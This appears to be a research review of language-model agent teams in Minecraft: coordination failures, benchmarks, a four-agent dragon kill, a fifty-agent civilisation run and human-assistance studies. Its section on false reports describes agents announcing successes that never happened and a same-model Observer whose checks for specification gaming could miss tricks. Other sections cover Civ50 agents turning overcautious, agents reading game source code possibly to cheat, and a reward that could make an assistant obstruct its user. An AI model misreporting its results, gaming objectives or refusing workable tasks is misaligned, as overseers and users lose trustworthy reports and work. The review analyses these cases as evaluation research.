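Andy learned about the coal and correctly told Jill that Andy had sticks, Jill had coal, and they could therefore make a campfire. But Andy didn't ask for anything. Jill, who had no recipe, decided that they still needed charcoal, which players make by smelting wood. The agents went looking for things they didn't need and failed the task, although they could have finished it if Jill had handed over one piece of coal.

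A second pair failed in a similar way when trying to craft a compass. Jill knew that it needed four iron ingots but didn't make this clear, and Andy tried to craft it with two.

A failure to make a bookshelf looks like the same problem but had a different cause. The shelf needs six planks and three books. One agent had two books and its partner had one. When the first agent asked the scaffold for a crafting plan, the plan was based only on that agent's items, so it listed the sugar cane and rabbit hide needed to make a third book. The agents followed the plan instead of pooling their books. Better communication might have prevented this, but so might a planning command that included the whole team's items.

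### Missing information

White and colleagues report that performance fell by as much as 15% when agents had to explain detailed plans to each other, but their detailed results are less consistent. In the two-agent cooking tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 92% of the time when both agents had all the recipes, 75% when one agent lacked some, and 67% when both did. GPT-4o's success rates in the same conditions were 58%, 58% and 83%. Judging by the percentages, only six tasks hid recipes from both agents, so a single task changes that score by 17 percentage points.

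Pooled across the four models tested, the success rate in cooking was 60% with full recipes and 46% with recipes hidden from both agents. In crafting, the rates were 50% and 45%. Having to explain a recipe probably makes cooking harder, but these tests are too small to show how much, and the crafting difference could easily be chance.

Alem provides stronger evidence that information matters. Joint scores dropped sharply when agents lost their messages, and Tessera and colleagues found that agents also depended on being told which tasks were joint. At the hardest setting, Google's Gemma 4 31B earned 8.8% of the available reward for joint tasks when it received the coordination rules and a cue at each joint task, but only 0.7% when it received just the ordinary rules of Craftax.

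The researchers also had another model classify the agents' messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to coordinate timing in 36% of its messages, compared with 22% for Gemma, and assigned actions to teammates more often. This fits Gemini's higher joint score, but the messages may not have caused it, because the two models differ in many other ways.

More talk can also get in the way. Jian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game*, tried to make agents ask for help only when it was worthwhile. When an agent gets stuck, fixed rules settle the obvious cases. For the rest, the scaffold calculates a score:

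$$S = (\text{weighted sum of } C, R \text{ and } I) - (\text{weighted sum of } L \text{ and } H)$$

Each capital letter on the right is a rating from 0 to 3, and its weight sets how much it counts. $C$ is how critical the blocked step is, $R$ is how much more easily a teammate could solve the problem, and $I$ is how much later work depends on it. $L$ is how easily the agent could solve it alone, and $H$ is how often it has already asked. If the score is high, the agent starts a brief exchange of formatted requests. If it is low, the agent handles the problem alone, and for scores in between, a language model decides whether to ask. For example, an agent short of planks would make some itself, but it might ask for a component it couldn't make.

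Jian and colleagues added this system to the MineCollab scaffold and tested it on building tasks that split the materials between agents. The share of the blueprint completed rose from 21.5% to 32.8%, and the number of messages fell from 78 to 11. In the original version, 61% of requests for help concerned problems the agent could have solved alone.

This is consistent with the results from Alem, where agents need messages to act together at the right moment. The new system also included a program that automatically crafts, smelts or collects missing items, so part of the gain may have come from better individual skill. Testing the original agents with the same program would show how much of the gain it explains.

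### Delay

TickingCollabBench isolates the effect of delay by running the same tasks with and without pausing the game while a model is thinking. Yi and colleagues also compared a single model that plans for everyone with agents that plan separately and negotiate. The table gives GPT-5.1's success rates.

| Task | One planner, paused | One planner, real time | Separate agents, paused | Separate agents, real time | All-knowing planner |
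|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shelter | 42% | 15% | 24% | 2% | 91% |
| Mine vanishing blocks | 62% | 5% | 54% | 0% | 80% |
| Fight a boss | 28% | 6% | 40% | 3% | 59% |

A call to the model took about 20 seconds. On average, a team had 44 seconds before disaster reached the shelter, 33 before the shortest-lived blocks vanished, and 25 before a new wave of enemies could kill everyone in the boss fight. One call could therefore use up most of those 25 seconds. A team that failed in real time might have had a good plan but produced it too late.

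The all-knowing planner is a program, not a language model. It receives the true state of the game and assigns jobs by rules the researchers wrote. Its lead over the paused teams can't be due to their thinking time, but it could come from better information or better planning. Giving GPT-5.1 the same information would separate these two explanations.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Minecraft*, propose letting agents plan while they act. One process keeps asking the language model for the next action and stores only the latest answer. Another carries out the current action and then picks up whatever is stored. If the model judges the new action urgent, it can interrupt the current one. Suppose that planning always takes $T_{\text{plan}}$ and acting always takes $T_{\text{act}}$. Without interruptions, $n$ actions then take

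$$T = T_{\text{plan}} + (n-1)\max(T_{\text{plan}}, T_{\text{act}}) + T_{\text{act}}$$

instead of $n(T_{\text{plan}} + T_{\text{act}})$. For ten actions of 30 seconds each, with 20 seconds of planning, the total falls from 500 seconds to 320. For ten actions of 5 seconds, it falls only from 250 to 205, because the agent still spends most of its time waiting for the model.

Li and colleagues therefore give agents long actions, so a single command to obtain an item also gathers the materials and makes the tools required for it. This helps an agent that is collecting iron, but if lava appears, the team still has to wait for the model to respond.

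A slow model can score poorly for reasons other than its speed. In PillagerBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 35% fewer points than Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and took 25 seconds per response, compared with Gemini's 5. But the agents made their first plan before the match and seldom needed another. By Schipper and colleagues' formula, o3-mini's agents spent about 9 seconds of each two-minute match waiting for responses, and Gemini's about 3. The six-second difference is 5% of the match, so most of the gap in scores must have another cause. The o3-mini team did more sabotage, which may have left less time for scoring.

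### Poor division of work

Agents waste effort when they do the same job or undo each other's work. In TeamCraft, Long and colleagues measured how often agents' actions conflicted because they were doing the same thing at once. The rate was 1% when one model controlled the whole team and 15% when each agent had its own model. With separate models, it reached 24% in teams of four. The separately controlled agents couldn't talk to each other and saw less of the scene, so they had little chance to avoid duplication.

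The model had trained on teams of two and three, and when it centrally controlled four agents, it often gave the fourth nothing to do. In building tasks, each agent carried different blocks, so the team couldn't finish without those the fourth agent held.

MineCollab agents had similar trouble even though they could talk to each other. In one building task, an agent laid a stone floor and its teammates tore it up. In a cooking task, Andy needed sugar cane for a cake and thought Jill was fetching it. Bob had already collected it, but Andy kept asking Jill and then searched for more, though there was none.

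White and colleagues found that success in cooking and crafting fell from as high as 90% with two agents to less than 30% with five. Part of this decline may come from the scoring. In their cooking examples, larger teams generally have more dishes to make, and one missing dish fails the task. If two agents succeed 90% of the time at making two dishes, each dish succeeds about 95% of the time. Five dishes at that rate would all succeed about 77% of the time. The rest of the drop suggests that agents interfere with each other.

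Some systems try to prevent this with a dependency graph, a map of which jobs must come before others. VillagerAgent, from 2024, splits a task into such a graph and hands out the parts that agents can do in parallel. *CausalMACE* (Chai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on the graph. It asks a language model whether one job depends on another under the rules of Minecraft, then reverses a rule, for instance by stating that players can place blocks they don't have, and asks again. If reversing the rules never changes the answer, the supposed dependency probably doesn't come from the game, and the system deletes it. Agents then take the sequences of jobs with the fewest teammates near the start.

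With two agents, CausalMACE completed 57% of the measured steps in building tasks, compared with 36% for VillagerAgent. The gains in cooking and escape-room puzzles were only four to five percentage points.

The building comparison may not be entirely fair, however. Chai and colleagues used GPT-4o and report a score of 36.45% for VillagerAgent, but Jian and colleagues report the same score with an older version of GPT-4. Separate experiments would be unlikely to match so closely, so at least one paper probably reused an earlier result. If Chai and colleagues did, some of their gain could come from the newer model.

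Their tests of individual components avoid this problem. With six agents, the full system completed 76% of the measured building steps, compared with 61% without the dependency check and 58% without any graph. An unchecked graph therefore helped little, perhaps because false dependencies made agents wait unnecessarily.

Elaborate planning doesn't always help. Schipper and colleagues' own system, TactiCrafter, has separate parts for tactics, game rules and the opponent's behaviour. It won 46% of its matches, compared with 42% for a system that used a single prompt to write both players' programs before the match. Each system played about 150 matches, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

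### Weak individual skill

A team can also fail because its members play badly, and Alem helps identify this by scoring ordinary and joint tasks separately. At the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the reward for ordinary tasks, not far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13.8%. Weak play alone is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's much lower joint score.

For most of the other models, the separation is less useful. The average total score stayed at about 6% from the easiest setting to the hardest, even though joint tasks are much more difficult in the hardest setting. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most teams coordinated too unreliably for the setting to matter. Many teams also never got beyond the most basic achievements, and a team that can't obtain iron won't reach the joint tasks that require it.

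The strongest teams also had room to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned only 18% of the reward for tasks that require agents to act in the same step, and no other language model exceeded 9%. On joint building projects, for which agents must first gather materials and make tools, Gemini earned 7% and the reinforcement-learning team earned nothing. Three of the researchers played one session at the hardest setting and earned 22.1% of the total reward, compared with Gemini's 15.4%. The researchers used only 455 of the 10,000 steps allowed.

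Some of Gemini's cooperation seems to depend on general planning ability. When its reasoning was reduced to the minimum, its joint score fell from 17.5% to 9.7% and its score on ordinary tasks fell from 13.8% to 10.3%. Removing its private notes lowered the joint score to 13.1% but hardly changed its score on ordinary tasks. Gemini often used the notes to plan several turns ahead, for example when to give wood to a particular teammate. Gemma mostly used its notes to record its current position and status, and removing them made little difference to its joint score.

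Agents also make mistakes that better communication wouldn't correct, because they misread what they see or don't know enough about the game. In TeamCraft, a model that received the position of every block as text did much better than models that worked from images. GPT-4o often misjudged positions in the images and placed blocks in the wrong spot. A trained model that had never farmed beetroot tried to plant beef, which it knew from the smelting tasks.

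White and colleagues showed that training can make up for some missing skill. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on successful games by the larger Llama model. The smaller model's success rate in crafting rose from zero to 28%, higher than GPT-4o's 17%, even though the test used different items from the training.

Yang and colleagues tested shared knowledge graphs in their multi-player Crafter, and these also seem to have mainly helped agents individually. Each agent uses its graph to link its experiences to the goals they served, and updates it with messages from teammates. Replacing a lone agent's simpler memory with the graph saved far more steps than adding five teammates it could talk to. The graph also contained Crafter's technology tree from the start, so agents didn't have to discover the recipes.

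### Which benchmarks can tell the causes apart

Researchers can identify a cause most clearly by changing one condition and keeping the task the same.

| Possible cause | Useful comparison | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Recipes visible or hidden (MineCollab); messages on or off (Alem) | MineCollab has few tasks per condition |
| Delay | Game paused or running (TickingCollabBench) | Doesn't show whether the plan was good |
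| Poor division of work | Rate of conflicting actions (TeamCraft) | Separate agents also have less information |
| Weak individual skill | Ordinary tasks against joint tasks (Alem) | Weak teams never reach many of the joint tasks |

PillagerBench can show which team is better but is less useful for explaining why, because all four causes affect the score. None of the five benchmarks tests every cause on the same tasks.

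Researchers could use MineCollab's cooking tasks to find out why teams of agents fail. They could repeat a failed task with the recipes visible to everyone, then with the game paused while the models think, then with the dishes assigned in advance, and finally with a reliable program carrying out each agent's instructions. If assigning the dishes were the only change that helped, the team would need a better way to divide its work. Some failures might need two changes at once, since an agent that learned the recipe for rabbit stew would still fail if it couldn't catch the rabbit.

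## What do teams of language-model agents do when left to play for hours?

Teams of language-model agents left to play for hours divide up the work, write rules for themselves and build their own tools. In October 2026, a team of four finished Minecraft this way. A group of fifty, told to build a civilisation, spent most of its time in crowded shelters rationing food. Each result comes from a single run, and the runs differed in so many ways that the contrast is hard to explain.

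### Four agents, one objective

Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind Video PreTraining, told Scientific American in 2025 that killing the Ender Dragon was an even bigger goal for AI than finding diamonds. Faldor and colleagues gave that goal to four copies of Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model meant mainly for software engineering and office work. The agents played under the names auratian, bulicame, gyldenia and janesick. Each ran on its own cloud machine and kept both private notes and notes the whole team could read.

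The researchers gave the agents one paragraph of instructions about the game. The agents had to defeat the dragon, by any means within the rules of survival mode, and decide among themselves how to share the work. The researchers also gave them general instructions, which they use in other environments too, to check the result of each action, record what they learned, report honestly and not exploit flaws in the environment. The agents received no strategy for Minecraft. The researchers generated a random world, set the difficulty to Easy and disabled cheat commands.

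The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, or about 81 days in the game. By then it had run 2,783 programs, sent 229 chat messages and died 605 times. Its model use up to then would have cost about $520 at an introductory price and twice that at the standard price. Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the agent was reading results, thinking or writing the next program while the game continued around its character, which probably helps to explain the deaths.

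Nobody assigned roles, but ten minutes in, janesick proposed a division of labour in the chat. Auratian answered within a minute with a different plan, and gyldenia replied "Copy that!" Soon gyldenia was looking for food, beds and flint, bulicame was digging for diamonds, janesick was smelting iron and making tools, and auratian was preparing the portal to the Nether, which the team lit after an hour and 42 minutes. The roles later changed with the work, and gyldenia, who had been gathering food, destroyed six of the dragon's ten crystals.

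### How losses became shared rules

The team needed pearls and blaze powder to make Eyes of Ender. An Enderman teleports toward a player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall and can't fit under a two-block ceiling. Three of the agents built low shelters in a Nether forest, let the Endermen come to them, and had 15 pearls in a shared chest after five and a half hours.

The team took more than six hours to bring the blaze powder home. Janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions, and a fireball from a Ghast, a flying Nether monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items. After the fireball, auratian posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later janesick posted the underlying cause and a fix.

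The agents also used code to pass on what they learned. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix appears in 655 programs, about a quarter of the total, and all four agents wrote some of them. Other helpers counted items or kept a character afloat while its agent was thinking. The most widely used helper was a counter that stopped code left running when one of the agents' programs ran out of time, because that code could interfere with the next program. More than half of all their programs refer to the counter.

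Faldor and colleagues also counted friendly messages by searching the chat for simple patterns. The crafting fix is better evidence of cooperation than that count, because the programs show that teammates used what gyldenia had found.

### Finding the stronghold and saving the Eyes

A thrown Eye of Ender soon falls and sometimes shatters, so following one after another to the stronghold would have put hours of work in the Nether at risk. Janesick threw two Eyes from different places instead, recorded each one's position every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where their paths would cross:

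$$P_1 + t_1 u_1 = P_2 + t_2 u_2$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the places from which janesick threw the Eyes, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the directions in which they flew, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the unknown distances to the crossing point. Each position has an east–west and a north–south coordinate, so there are two equations for the two unknowns. The first throw started at (17.5, −164.5) and flew in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The lines crossed at (432, −1376), about 1,280 metres along that path. The portal room was at (463, −1406), so the estimate was off by

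$$\sqrt{31^2 + 30^2} \approx 43 \text{ metres}$$

Human players have long found strongholds the same way, so janesick may have recalled the method rather than invented it. It still had to turn the method into a working program.

The team then had to carry twelve Eyes 1.3 kilometres from its village. On the way, auratian drowned while carrying all of them, eight metres from bulicame. Auratian and janesick each sent bulicame the exact spot and the minute when the Eyes would disappear, and bulicame collected all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare. It might have noticed them anyway, since Mineflayer reports nearby items, but it learned from the messages how urgent the job was. After 13 hours and 17 minutes, the team had opened the portal to the End.

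### Fourteen hours with the dragon

The dragon fight took longer than everything before it. The dragon killed the agents 69 times, and each death sent a character back to the Overworld. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state from the game, including a number for what it was doing, and wrote more rules, such as never to wait on the platform where they arrived and to approach the dragon only when it was perched.

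At one point the dragon got stuck. The agents worked out that it would reset if they all left the End, and that the fastest way out was to die. All four jumped into the void within six minutes.

About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that the crystals kept healing the dragon and then worked out how to reach them with stacks of dirt. Destroying all ten took 4 hours and 40 minutes. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal was destroyed, when bulicame had 2.5 of 20 health points left.

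The crystals' role is among the best-known facts about this fight, yet the team fought for more than seven hours before an agent identified them as the problem. The model's knowledge of Minecraft from its training evidently made the run easier, but the agents didn't reliably use it when they needed it.

### False reports and the agent that looked for cheating

Some of the agents' messages were untrue. Auratian's program once announced a success that hadn't happened. Auratian corrected it two minutes later, explaining that the message came from "an unguarded script branch", meaning that the program had sent a prewritten announcement without checking the result. Janesick reported returning with twelve portions of blaze powder one second after burning to death. That message was probably prewritten too, and gyldenia noticed the contradiction within three minutes.

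Neither case looks like an attempt to deceive. But a teammate who believed janesick would have planned around blaze powder that no longer existed, just as if janesick had lied. The agents caught both errors, which is encouraging, but a list of corrections leaves out any errors nobody caught. The chat has only 229 messages, so researchers could check every factual claim in it against the server's log.

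A fifth copy of Gemini 4 Argon, called the Observer, watched the run without playing. Its instructions were to check the players' claims against the record and to report made-up results and specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal wording of an objective in a way its designer did not intend. Neither the Observer nor the researchers, who reviewed a sample of the logs, reported any specification gaming. The researchers could have paused or stopped the run at any time but saw no reason to.

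This is useful evidence that the agents did not cheat constantly or blatantly, but weaker evidence that they never cheated. The Observer is the same model as the players, so it would probably also accept any trick that they treated as ordinary play. A sample can also miss rare events. If five of the 2,783 programs had broken a rule and reviewers had read a random tenth of all the programs, they would have had a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of missing all five.

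The finding of "no specification gaming" also depends on what Faldor and colleagues counted as gaming. They allowed the players to use Mineflayer's X-ray view and read the dragon's internal state. They also allowed them to reset a stuck dragon by emptying its world, which could count as exploiting a flaw in the environment, although people use the same shortcut.

The evidence also leaves unclear whether the agents had outside help. None of the programs that ran in the game made a network request, and neither the chat nor the Observer's report mentions one. But the agents also had web search on their own machines, and those programs wouldn't show whether an agent had used it to look up a strategy.

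### Two earlier dragon kills

Faldor and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their run was the first in which AI agents finished Minecraft on their own using only the standard Mineflayer library and no game-specific tools written by people. The restriction on tools matters because they also cite two hobby projects that had already reported killing the dragon.

A single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 beat Minecraft on Normal difficulty on 15 September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, the agent took 3 hours and 56 minutes, made 388 tool calls, died once and cost about $93. Another project paired a planner with a model that selected actions. It used a fixed world that speedrunners favour and Peaceful difficulty, which removes most monsters.

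The Claude agent worked alone on a harder setting and took about a seventh of the time the Gemini team needed. However, it had 37 ready-made tools for high-level Minecraft actions, while the Gemini agents had to write and debug code for nearly everything beyond walking, digging and crafting. The tools probably explain much of the difference, but the models and worlds also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that one agent is better than four.

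The researchers didn't give a single Gemini agent the same objective, so it's unclear from this run whether four agents were faster than one or only used four times as much computing. The success could also have been luck. Faldor and colleagues report that it was the first launch they tried, which rules out a long series of hidden failures, but one success is weak evidence of how often the agents would succeed.

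### Fifty agents build a bureaucracy

Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a much larger group. Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, ran the experiments with Olam Labs, which builds multi-agent environments for AI developers. According to Distractify's *Om Buddhdev*, Olam Labs was in Y Combinator's Summer 2026 batch, so the partners were not independent of each other.

In the Civ50 experiment, 50 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in a survival world with the goal "Build a thriving civilization." They acted through tools based on Mineflayer, could send each other direct messages, and had a shared computer for files and a directory of all the agents.

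Within 90 seconds of starting, the agents had cut down almost every tree nearby. An agent called Ada also became their leader without being chosen. Ada came first in the directory, and 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first message to it, according to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*. Ada received 616 direct messages in all. It wrote a settlement plan, and other agents began asking it for approval.

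Then night fell. One agent, Rafe, was mining coal when a zombie chased it down. Another, Vera, killed a zombie and a skeleton while placing torches, carried fertiliser made from the skeleton's bone to the farm, and died there to a spider. The group suffered 22 deaths in the first 20 minutes and only 12 in the remaining two hours and 40 minutes. (Xataka's *Pusieron a unos agentes de IA a jugar al Minecraft* puts all 34 deaths on the first night, but the original post does not.)

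After the third night, about an hour into the run, Ada told the others to stop optional building and distant scouting and to wait in lit, closed shelters until they received short tasks. Food was running out, so an agent called Ines kept a list of who was hungry and approved withdrawals from the chests, including one for a single cooked cod.

The agents kept adding procedures. When Ada threw a roast chicken to Noor, a hungry agent, a third agent picked it up and ate it. The group held a blameless review and decided that rations must go into chests labelled with the recipient's name. Berliner Zeitung reports that the word "throw" appeared in 7 messages before the incident and 125 afterwards, 85 of them warnings. Another agent, Bram, asked eleven others for string to make a fishing rod, eventually killed a spider to get some, and was then too hungry to walk to the water. Tom's Hardware's *AI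 agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* quotes the researchers' best-known example, in which four agents took 11 minutes to appoint a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat plant.

Some of this caution made sense. Ada's first plan listed six wheat plants, and a loaf of bread takes three wheat, so the known farm would have produced two loaves for 50 agents. Losing equipment also hurts a group that has little of it. But Y Combinator points out that the agents lost nothing else when they died. Minecraft characters even come back with full health and a full hunger bar, so a starving agent with an empty inventory risked almost nothing by going out to look for food.

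The researchers wrote that coding agents behave in similar ways when they fixate on a single step or become overcautious, but this is their impression from their own work, and they did not measure it here.

### GPT against Claude

The same project also had models compete in Bed Wars, a Minecraft contest in which each team tries to destroy the other's beds. Ten agents running GPT-6.1 Sol played ten running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to Xataka, GPT won six times and Claude three. The GPT teams attacked more and made more elaborate plans, while the Claude teams mostly defended.

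At one point, a fault in the agents' tools stopped them from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed the fault and shared workarounds, but several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. So the results partly reflect how well each team coped with broken software, a useful skill but separate from playing Bed Wars.

The models also played against each other in Mindustry, a separate game of factories, armies and defensive towers that Tom's Hardware mistakenly describes as part of Minecraft. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), says that each side had 50 agents and that GPT won six of the seven games. The researchers compared the GPT teams to a hive, with highly specialized jobs and constant messaging. The Claude teams had a single leader but made decisions more democratically.

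These scores are weak evidence that either style is better. Two evenly matched teams would produce a score at least as lopsided as six to three about half the time, and at least as lopsided as six to one about 12% of the time. Even if GPT is stronger in these games, the reason could be better individual play.

ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), a summary of a ZDNet article, reports that GPT agents looked for source code to gain an advantage and Claude agents did not. Mindustry's code is public, so reading it could be anything from careful preparation to cheating, depending on what the agents had been told and where they looked.

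### An earlier civilisation

In 2024 the company Altera ran Minecraft simulations with up to about a thousand agents. *Project Sid* (2024) presents these as steps toward an AI civilisation. Its abstract reports that the agents developed specialised roles on their own, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on culture and religion. Harper described in Tom's Hardware a village whose bots had introduced taxes and spread Pastafarianism, a parody religion.

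The agents invented less than this suggests. The researchers wrote the initial tax law and assigned some agents to campaign for or against it. They also created the religion's first priests and instructed them to win converts. They tracked its spread largely by looking for its vocabulary, such as "spaghetti", in what other agents said. That can show that an idea spreads among agents, but not whether the agents believe it.

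The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on the scaffold, which ran separate modules for memory, social awareness, speech and action. When the researchers removed the social modules, agents mostly failed to settle into distinct roles. Altera's *What is Project Sid?* describes additions meant to keep agents from repeating the same actions endlessly, and acknowledges that civilisations are hard to benchmark. Robert Yang, who led the project, told Science Focus in *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* that the team had added mechanisms to stop the society from collapsing.

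Critics thought reports of the project were exaggerated. The agents made only very high-level choices and left the rest to the surrounding software, and in video footage they looked far from capable. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that the right software around a language model can keep hundreds of agents active and in different jobs for a while, but calling the result a civilisation adds little.

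### Why did four succeed and fifty stall?

The Gemini team and the Civ50 group spent a similar total number of agent-hours in the game, but they used that time very differently.

| | Gemini team | Civ50 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 | 50 |
| Length of run | 27.2 hours | 3 hours |
| Total agent-hours | 109 | 150 |
| Messages per agent-hour | 2.1 | 39 |
| Deaths per agent-hour | 5.6 | 0.2 |

The successful team talked much less and died more than 20 times as often. Part of the difference in deaths comes from the goal, since killing the dragon requires going to dangerous places. The Gemini agents also had a clear end point and a sequence of steps that players have documented thoroughly. "Thriving" has no end point, so an agent could reasonably treat staying alive in a shelter as part of the task.

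Team size is another plausible cause. Four agents form 6 pairs that might need to coordinate, while 50 agents form 1,225. Fifty agents starting in one place also need far more food than the surrounding land supplies. But teams of the same size and model were active enough to win at Mindustry, so 50 GPT agents don't become paralyzed in every game. Unlike in the survival game, characters in Mindustry don't need to eat, and each team had an opponent to beat.

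Easily overlooked details of the scaffold could matter. Ada became the leader because of the order of names in a directory. If each agent had seen the names in a different order, the requests might have gone to many agents, and no single agent could have told the whole group to stay indoors. The Gemini team's chat reached everyone at once, so its members had less need for a central coordinator. The Gemini team's instructions also told agents to build tools when manual work slowed them down. The models themselves may also differ in how they respond to danger.

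Two runs can't separate these explanations, because the goal, team size, model and scaffold all changed together. Fortune (2025) reports that a Google team ran 180 controlled experiments to learn when several agents do better than one, and that planning in a Minecraft environment was one of the four kinds of task. A useful start here would take only 20 runs. Researchers could keep the model and scaffold fixed and test each goal with teams of four and of fifty, running each combination five times for three hours. The teams probably wouldn't kill the dragon in that time, but three hours is long enough to see which ones reach the Nether, which the Gemini team did in under two. At the Gemini team's average cost per agent-hour, all 20 runs would cost less than $8,000.

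Five runs of each kind would be enough to detect only a large difference. If the groups of fifty stalled under both goals, researchers would have to repeat some runs with well-stocked farms to learn whether the cause was the number of agents or the shortage of bread.

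## How well do agents do what human players want?

In a 2025 study of 16 people, an agent that couldn't see the plan helped people build a house in Minecraft, but they found it less helpful than a skilled human player. This study is among the best evidence on the question. Several other tests don't include human players or replace them with AI systems.

Helping a person is harder than helping an identical agent. The four Gemini agents that killed the dragon had the same instructions and a goal that was easy to verify. A player who asks for a nice house by the lake has some details in mind that the agent doesn't know, and may be undecided about others. Minecraft also has no built-in measure of whether a house is nice. A person is also harder to predict than a copy of the agent, and may start with the roof, make mistakes or change the plan halfway through.

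### Tasks without a score

In 2021, researchers began a series of competitions called MineRL BASALT, built around tasks that are easy to describe but hard to score. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists four: find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, pen up animals without disrupting a village, and safely build a village house. Entrants received a short description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function, which the organisers left out to avoid specification gaming. Under their proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), entrants could train agents on any kind of feedback that people with a little instruction could give.

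To compare two agents, the organisers ran them in the same world and asked a human judge which video showed the task done better. A rating system turned thousands of these judgements into scores. The best entries of 2021 beat the organisers' baseline, an agent that imitated the recordings. But they succeeded at finding a cave far less often than people do, even though it was meant to be the easiest task.

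The third-placed team tried to learn what people wanted by training a network to predict which of two clips a judge would prefer. The network was right more than 80% of the time, but training an agent on its predictions brought no visible improvement. Because the team had run short of time, it had generated the preferences with rules that ranked human play above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. A network trained on these rankings could learn to tell people from agents without learning what judges look for in, for example, a scenic waterfall.

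In 2022, entrants could start from the Video PreTraining network, which already knew how to move around. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these scores, where higher is better:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Expert human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
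| Winning entry | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| Organisers' baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

On average, the winner closed about 40% of the gap between the baseline and the experts. It closed 60% of the gap on the waterfall task but less than 20% on the animal pen task.

The winning team wrote scripts for the parts of each task that a person could specify and used machine learning for the rest, so the programmers supplied much of the understanding of what judges wanted. A team that learned directly from human comparisons came ninth, and the organisers gave it a research prize for following the intent of the contest. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that entrants can usually find a way to place high without following that intent.

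BASALT tests whether a stranger likes what an agent has done in Minecraft. The agents had no other player in the game to watch or ask. *BEDD* (2023) collects BASALT's demonstrations and evaluations for later research.

### Building a house the agent can't see

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) put an assistant in the same world as the person it was helping. The person sees a blueprint of a house as a transparent overlay. The assistant sees the blocks and the person's actions but never the blueprint, and it can't ask questions. The building site measures only 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but there are about $10^{400}$ possible houses. Materials are unlimited, so nobody has to mine or worry about survival.

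This is an assistance game, in which both players receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. Here the reward is the progress made in one step:

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

$\theta$ is the blueprint, $s$ and $s'$ are the building site before and after both players act, and $d$ is the number of blocks the players would still have to place or break to match the blueprint. They gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

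The assistant can't calculate this, so it estimates the blueprint. A neural network takes in everything both players have done so far and gives, for each spot on the site, a probability for every type of block. It learned to do this by practising with simulated people and checking its predictions against the blueprints afterwards. The assistant then averages the reward over what it believes:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid h)\, R(\theta)$$

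where $h$ is the history of play. Suppose the network gives a probability $p$ that an empty spot should hold stone. Placing stone there has an expected reward of

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot (-1) = 2p - 1$$

At 70% confidence, the assistant expects to gain 0.4 points. At 40%, it expects to lose 0.2, so it does better to wait until the person's next moves resolve the uncertainty. Some jobs need little information. For instance, the assistant can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it.

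The assistant looks further ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and spends more time on the promising ones. At each step, the network predicts the person's next action, and each predicted action changes the estimate of the blueprint. During training, the network also learns to choose the actions that the search selects. By the end of training, it did this so well that switching off the search during play made no difference.

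Standard reinforcement learning did badly at the same job. An assistant trained with PPO had to learn both to guess the house and to build it from a single noisy reward. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then rewarded it only for its own blocks and added a further incentive to place correct ones, after which it built 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27% with the same simulated partner. The researchers warn that the changed reward could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own work may earn more by keeping the person from working.

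### What makes a good practice partner

The assistant needs far more practice than real people could provide, so it trains with simulated people, and their realism matters a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with an experienced player helping, and tried several ways of imitating them. Real people working alone finished 80% of a house in ten minutes. Simulated people trained only to maximise reward finished 99% or more, and their individual actions looked little like a person's. Those trained to copy the recordings acted more realistically but finished at most 41%, probably because small mistakes added up. Combining copying with search came closest to the real people's result, at 75%.

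Assistants that had practised with the reward-maximising partners did worst when paired with other simulated people. Those partners built flawlessly, so the assistants had little experience of builders who are slow or make mistakes.

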